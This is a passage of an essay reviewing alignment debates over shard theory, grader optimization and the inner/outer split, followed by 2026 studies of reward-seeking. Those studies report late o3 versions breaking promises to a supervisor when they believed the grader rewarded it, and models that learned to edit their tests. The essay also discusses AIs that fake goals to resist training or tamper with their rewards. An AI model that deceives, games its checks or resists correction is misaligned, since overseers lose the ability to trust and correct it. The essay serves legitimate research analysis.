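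Shah accepted this reasoning but not the conclusion that values-executors are more promising. He thought both problems were "shadows of a deeper problem", accurately evaluating the plans an AI produces. If developers can't do this, they will sometimes reward plans that arise from the wrong motives, and so instill the wrong values. If they can, they already have a robust grader. Shah called this argument very loose. For example, an 80% solution might be enough to instill good values, while a grader optimizer might need one better than 99%.

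Turner's case depends on a gap of this kind. There is some reason to expect one, since a values-executor is exposed to the developers' grading errors only during training, whereas a grader optimizer keeps looking for them as long as it runs. But nobody in the exchange had shown how large the gap is. Shah also doubted that developers could stop worrying about a values-executor once training ended. He compared letting it become smarter to letting people edit their own brains, and he expected some of them to do so carelessly enough to destroy themselves.

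Shah challenged Foster to describe a way for a grader optimizer to fail that had no counterpart for a values-executor. Suppose Foster answered that a grader optimizer might alter its own brain to feel that it has lots of diamonds. Shah could reply that a values-executor rewarded when it saw diamonds might come to value the sight of them, and then alter its brain to see them everywhere.

Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding the reasons behind an AI's decisions. Developers who could read those reasons could reinforce the right motives during training, even if the AI's plans were too complicated for them to judge. Shah was willing to count this as evaluating plans accurately, and by then they largely agreed. Foster granted that values-executors were not obviously more promising.

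He still favored values-executors on balance. Even if developers could detect when a grader optimizer was trying to cheat, they would have to keep checking permanently, and the AI would have no motive to help. Foster asked why developers who understood an AI that well would not simply give it the motives they wanted. Shah replied that people do not know what they want. They might prefer an AI that only does scientific research, or one that helps them work out their values, and he thought values-executors were a poor fit for such tasks. He expected some third design to be better than either, but between the two he would choose grader optimizers.

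### Would the values survive as the AI matures?

Thane Ruthenis thought Turner had described most human behavior correctly, but he expected a sufficiently capable mind to outgrow it. He imagined value-child, the boy in Turner's parable who cares about working hard, moving to a tropical island during a pandemic. The boy's lessons are online, his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him, and he can put off watching recorded lectures indefinitely. The shards that kept him working at school no longer apply. Without waiting for new ones to form, the boy can work out what the old ones were for, make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan ahead to avoid distractions.

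Ruthenis expected a superintelligent AI to work out what all of its shards are for and combine them into a single explicit goal, which it could maximize even if it could not maximize a shard. Small errors could then become fatal. He compared this to a kind person who has separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend, decides that they add up to utilitarianism, and then does extreme things in its name. An AI that values keeping humans around might similarly conclude that this served a more abstract purpose that did not require humans.

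Foster replied that the boy's shards would still control his behavior, because something in him must already favor working hard for him to adopt it as a goal. Ruthenis gave another example, of a man who bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. The man never pictures the night in detail, so his dislike of spiders doesn't affect his plan, and he wakes up with one on his nose. If he had explicitly known that he wanted to avoid spiders, he would have checked the plan for them. Foster agreed that people can learn to make such checks, but argued that the man would notice the spiders in his plan and carry on unless something in him still objected to them.

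Foster also questioned why an AI would want to combine its values into one goal. Someone who values time with their family would not first spend years ranking all possible worlds. If the AI needs a successor, it can make an exact copy of itself and avoid the risk of getting the goal wrong. Ruthenis agreed that combining values would be difficult at first, but he expected a superintelligence to find it easy and to do it if a single goal made it more effective.

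Foster's argument gives the AI a reason to combine its values carefully, but it offers less protection to everyone else. Even a careful AI could approve of a result that horrifies its developers.

Ruthenis was defending the idea of a wrapper-mind, the term nostalgebraist (2022) used in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* for a mind that combines a general ability to solve problems with one fixed goal. On December 28, 2022, he published a further argument, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, based on how training works. If the training environments are varied enough, no fixed set of habits will earn high rewards in all of them, so the AI will have to invent new strategies. Ruthenis expected training to favor AIs that always aim those strategies at the reward, because pursuing any other goal would sometimes earn less of it. He thought training would push AIs in this direction but might not get them all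 the way there.

A commenter objected that an AI with a different goal could earn the same rewards by pretending, so training could not distinguish the two. By the time an AI could invent strategies this well, it might also be able to stop training from changing it. Ruthenis and the commenter eventually agreed that a capable AI would need to invent strategies for unfamiliar situations, and that it might still end up with a goal its developers had not intended. They still disagreed about whether the ability to invent strategies would control the shards or be a tool for them to use.

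Turner had anticipated a related worry in a footnote to his essay, which presents an imagined conversation with Soares. The imaginary Soares suspects him of hiding the hard part of the problem. He argues that an AI that gets smarter will in effect consider more options, which should bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds will not want to get "smarter" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will reject such a change if it can predict the result. The imaginary Soares says that the AI must then solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner replies that this is a different and easier problem, because the AI has advantages that human developers lack. But his argument depends on the AI's ability to predict how a change will affect it, which may be weakest early on, when the AI still knows little about how its own mind works.

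## Should alignment be divided into an inner and an outer problem?

Turner's first three essays concern what a finished AI should care about. In the fourth, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he turns to how researchers hope to train it. He takes his target from an interview that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave to the AXRP podcast. Christiano doubted that anyone could look at an AI system and say which part was outer alignment and which was inner. He found the words most useful for one kind of plan, in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has adopted it and optimizes for nothing else. Turner breaks the plan into three steps:

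1. Capture what people want in a loss function, to a very high degree.
2. Train the AI with that loss function.
3. Get the AI to care only about optimizing it.

Turner considers the first step unnecessary and extremely hard, because a smart AI that optimizes for the function will look for its flaws. If the AI's goal is a number that a physical machine computes, he thinks the step is impossible, since the AI can raise the number by altering the machine. Penalties for tampering don't solve this. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per time step for a million steps, while tampering costs 1,000 points per step for ten steps and then lets the AI award itself 100 points per step. Honest work earns a million points, and tampering earns almost 100 million. (An AI that judged every future by its present scoring rule would not be tempted, but it could still look for plans that fool the rule.)

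Turner rejects the second step's assumption that the function developers train with must also express the AI's goal. He also thinks the exclusive devotion in the third step is unnecessary, and suspects it would be very hard to produce. He expects that an AI that strongly valued both people and paperclips would protect people and make paperclips.

Christiano, commenting on a draft, thought the reward only had to track what people want in situations the AI can reach, closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ. This standard is weaker than requiring a perfect objective, but it is still demanding if the AI is much smarter than its developers.

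### Loss as a chisel

Turner's objection to the second step is based on the policy-gradient update, in which the reward multiplies a change to the network's weights. Suppose a network with one weight and two possible actions picks the first action 20% of the time, and the learning rate is 1. If it picks that action and gets a reward of 1, the update raises the action's probability to 36%. A reward of 2 would raise it to 55%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 20%. The rewards are never an input to the network. An engineer could delete the reward function after each update and restore it before the next, and the trained network would be the same.

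Turner therefore compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws themselves, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand.

On this view, penalizing an AI for breaking a rule can do harm even when the AI did break it. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people, and developers who test it with scenarios designed to make it leave the lab without permission. In one, the AI believes that someone outside is dying and would not survive the wait for permission. It leaves, and the developers penalize it. The resulting update weakens whatever led the AI to leave, which may include its concern for the dying person.

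The chisel view also leads Turner to focus on rewards in the early and middle parts of training, when developers can still shape the AI's values and supervision is easier. He thinks it hardly matters how developers score a superintelligent AI's plan for a high-tech factory, because such an AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change.

Shah accepts that Turner's description of training is more accurate than saying that training optimizes a network to get reward, though harder to reason with. He calls the simpler description the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning and Turner's the "quantum mechanics". A network may still learn to aim at reward. If it can work out from its surroundings how its developers will score it, it may think about the score before acting. When those actions earn high rewards, the updates will strengthen that way of thinking too.

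### Do people want what their brains reward?

As evidence against the third step, Turner compares adults with the reward circuitry in their own brains, rather than using the usual comparison with evolution, which he considers loose. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to activate that circuitry. In Turner's account, past rewards built up the soldier's loyalty to his friends, and that loyalty now motivates him directly. Under the inner/outer split, this loyalty counts as an inner alignment failure, and Turner thinks altruism and love of family do too.

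The circuitry would also make a poor goal. Turner cites a 1986 medical report on a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button that delivered it. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

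Turner concludes that human values have only ever arisen through inner alignment failures, so trying to eliminate such failures rules out the only method known to work. He guesses that this counts against the split by "around a bit or so". One bit of evidence doubles the odds against the split, so someone 90% confident that it is a good approach would drop to about 82%.

That modest figure seems reasonable. Turner's imaginary opponent points out that engineers did not build planes with flapping wings, and Turner himself notes that people come to find things rewarding because they go with other rewards. After he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose, he began to enjoy thinking about geese. What people value may therefore overlap with what they find rewarding more than the soldier's case suggests.

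Byrnes has a more practical worry, that the method is unreliable even in people. Many adults try to take care of their children, but many others don't, so he doesn't think the human example gives developers a strong reason to expect success. But in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, and he wants researchers to find out how they do so. Turner and Byrnes agree that people don't simply pursue reward, but if Byrnes is right, the exact form of the reward function matters a great deal, even though it need not describe the AI's goal.

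### What Turner exempts

Hubinger privately gave Turner a looser definition than the one Turner attacks. Under this definition, developers want an AI to have the goal that the reward function describes. If the function rewards collecting gold coins, the AI should care about gold coins.

Turner tests the definition by imagining an AI that solves mazes while he watches through one-way glass. He presses a reward button when the AI seems to touch a gold coin. A clever AI could fool him by replacing the window with a convincing video. But if training has already produced an AI that wants gold coins, it has no use for the trick, so Turner doesn't need to be impossible to fool. He presents this as a conversation with an imagined Hubinger, which the real Hubinger called "a pretty reasonable representation" of his view. The imagined Hubinger agrees that developers technically need not worry about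 such tricks, but thinks they should in practice, because they will probably need further rewards to rule out an interest in silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

Turner largely accepts this version and thinks it may fit some of his own stories about shards. He also doesn't object to rewarding a chess program for winning. The rules define a win exactly and the program can see the whole board, so nobody needs to work out what it would learn from a reward for taking a queen. More generally, he agrees that it is usually better to reward an AI for good behavior and penalize it for bad.

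Hubinger, one of the inventors of the split, had already criticized his own terminology before Turner published his essay. He wrote that its biggest mistake was to presume that an aligned model must be built by finding an aligned loss function and then getting a model that optimizes for it. He had therefore conceded that the split described one strategy rather than the whole problem. The remaining dispute was about how good the rewards must be under any other strategy.

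### Do the rewards still have to be right?

One commenter on the essay thought Turner had dismissed good reward functions too easily. The commenter distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar input. Some would never come up without a deliberate search, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes people enjoy kicking puppies. Others are missing from the training data but will come up naturally, and a reward function has to handle these. For example, it should not withhold a reward because the AI has hidden a diamond from the evaluation system.

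The commenter gave two reasons. First, if many concepts are close to the intended one, roughly correct rewards may teach the AI one of the others. Second, if those concepts blend into each other, a consistent error can gradually shift the AI's values without any conflict that the AI would notice. The error might be a few cubic zirconia among the diamonds, or software that freezes for a few minutes.

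Turner replied that only the rewards the AI actually receives matter, not the highest score the function could give. He also asked why a robust reward function should be the natural solution, since developers might build one and still get the wrong values. The first point is correct, but it does not answer the commenter, who was talking about rewards the AI would actually receive. In his diamond proposal, Turner had accepted that consistent errors would be serious. Under the chisel view, the reward function only has to avoid systematic mistakes in the situations that arise in training, rather than be impossible for any plan to fool. As the AI gets smarter, it will have more influence over those situations.

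A later reviewer agreed with Turner that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions do not directly set an AI's goal, but thought that this made alignment harder. If developers can't choose the goal by choosing the loss function, they have less control over the AI, and it may end up with bizarre values that nobody could have predicted from the training recipe. Turner admits that researchers are unlikely to develop a precise theory of what training instills before they need it. But he replies that making an AI devoted to its loss function would also require developers to produce a particular internal structure, using the same poorly understood training process. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that the split removes the need to understand what training instills, but it doesn't show that Turner's task is easy.

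On December 11, 2022, another researcher proposed keeping a two-step approach but dropping inner alignment. Developers would first find a function that scores an AI's policy, meaning everything it would do in any situation, and then find a policy that scores close to the maximum. The researcher agreed with Turner that an AI need not be devoted to the objective. A computer copy of a very ethical person's mind, for example, would have many other goals and could still be safe. Devotion also wouldn't guarantee safety, because a well-meaning but careless AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere before remembering that people need it.

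This plan keeps the part Turner considers hardest. A commenter thought it extremely likely that some policies would do harm while fooling the scoring function. The researcher replied that finding a function without this flaw was the first step, and hoped to use a mathematical model of the world in which developers could prove limits on what a policy would do. If the model's probabilities were never off by more than 1 percentage point, an outcome with zero probability in the model would have at most a 1% chance of happening in reality. That would be a strong guarantee, but developers would have to write down both the model and a definition of harm.

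### How researchers use the terms now

Researchers still use the terms "inner" and "outer" misalignment. In his December 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says good work on the two has helped clarify the problem, though he thinks nobody has a good solution.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma that supports Turner. In the brain-like AI he studies, one part of the system learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and inner alignment means these predictions are accurate. An AI with perfect predictions would see that hacking its own reward system would bring an enormous reward, and would want to do it. An AI that failed to see this would count as inner-misaligned. Byrnes prefers the second AI. He still calls the split an excellent starting point, but doesn't expect each half to have its own solution. Tools for reading an AI's thoughts, for instance, could help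 with both.

Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". Their developers did not have flawless reward functions, so this gives Turner's first objection some support. But these models are not the superintelligent AIs that Turner and his critics were arguing about.

### What did reward teach o3?

Researchers already had small examples of training that instilled something other than the rewarded goal. In one, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. This fits the chisel view well. But Turner had also told Shah that he expected training to give AIs direct goals and never to produce grader optimizers. Newer evidence makes that prediction look doubtful.

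The main evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They credit Turner with the point that a model can earn high rewards without thinking about reward at all, and they don't count such a model as reward-seeking.

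When the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader will act the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader by writing thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks and training the model on them. They trained one copy on documents saying that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over leadership's.

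The researchers found that they had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one authority's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree with the law, and adopted the style. Once the documents put the authorities in conflict, the method usually identified whom a model had learned to please. It worked less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

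Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions sided with the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, the leadership or European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

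They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to break the promise to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
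|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

These results weaken Turner's prediction, but they don't show that o3 was a grader optimizer in his sense, because pleasing the grader may not have been its main or only goal. They also strengthen his warning about what such an AI would do. Hubinger's stricter definition of inner alignment is getting a model to optimize for its reward function. o3 seems to have moved toward this, but its late version kept its promises only as long as it thought the grader wanted it to.

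Someone who favors the split could draw the opposite conclusion, that if training tends to produce AIs that please their graders, developers need better graders. Adding more training examples won't necessarily help, because a model that predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as one with the intended goal. This is a problem for the chisel view too, since training can't remove a motive that never affects the reward.

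The study also included two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the models learned to edit the tests. On one choice of coding style, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned a broader interest in satisfying graders as well as how to edit tests.

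Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks by how easy they are to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was contributing to the model's success in training.

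### When does training produce reward-seeking?

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The replication could compare Olmo before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers because its developers had published both versions. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their method right, so they warned that a negative result might only mean that the fake documents hadn't worked properly. But Olmo's training may also not have produced reward-seeking, in which case Turner's prediction would hold for some kinds of training and fail for others.

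One proposed explanation is variety. A habit that only helps in chess gets stronger only when the AI plays chess, while asking "what will score well here?" can help with every task. Ruthenis made a similar argument in December 2022. *Physics of RL* formalizes the idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers hope such measurements will help test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

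*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is closer to Turner's central claim. It deals with traits that the reward function doesn't target but that training selects for anyway, and tracks them with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how common a trait is, w is how successful each individual is, w̄ is the average success, and Cov measures how closely success and the trait go together. For a language model, the individuals are its outputs and success is their reward. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. If training reproduced outputs in proportion to their reward, the trait would rise to 26% after one round and 88% after ten. This could happen even if the reward function never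 referred to graders. This is what Turner meant when he said developers should ask what a reward will teach, as well as whether it describes what they want.

Turner had set a deadline for this kind of evidence. He wrote in December 2022 that he would become more pessimistic about understanding how loss shapes an AI if, within about a year, he had not experimentally verified insights that would not have happened without the chisel view. More than a year later, a reader quoted this passage and asked what he now thought, but Turner did not reply in the comments. The work on trait selection came almost four years after the essay, and it would be hard to credit to the chisel view alone, since the equation behind part of it dates from 1970.
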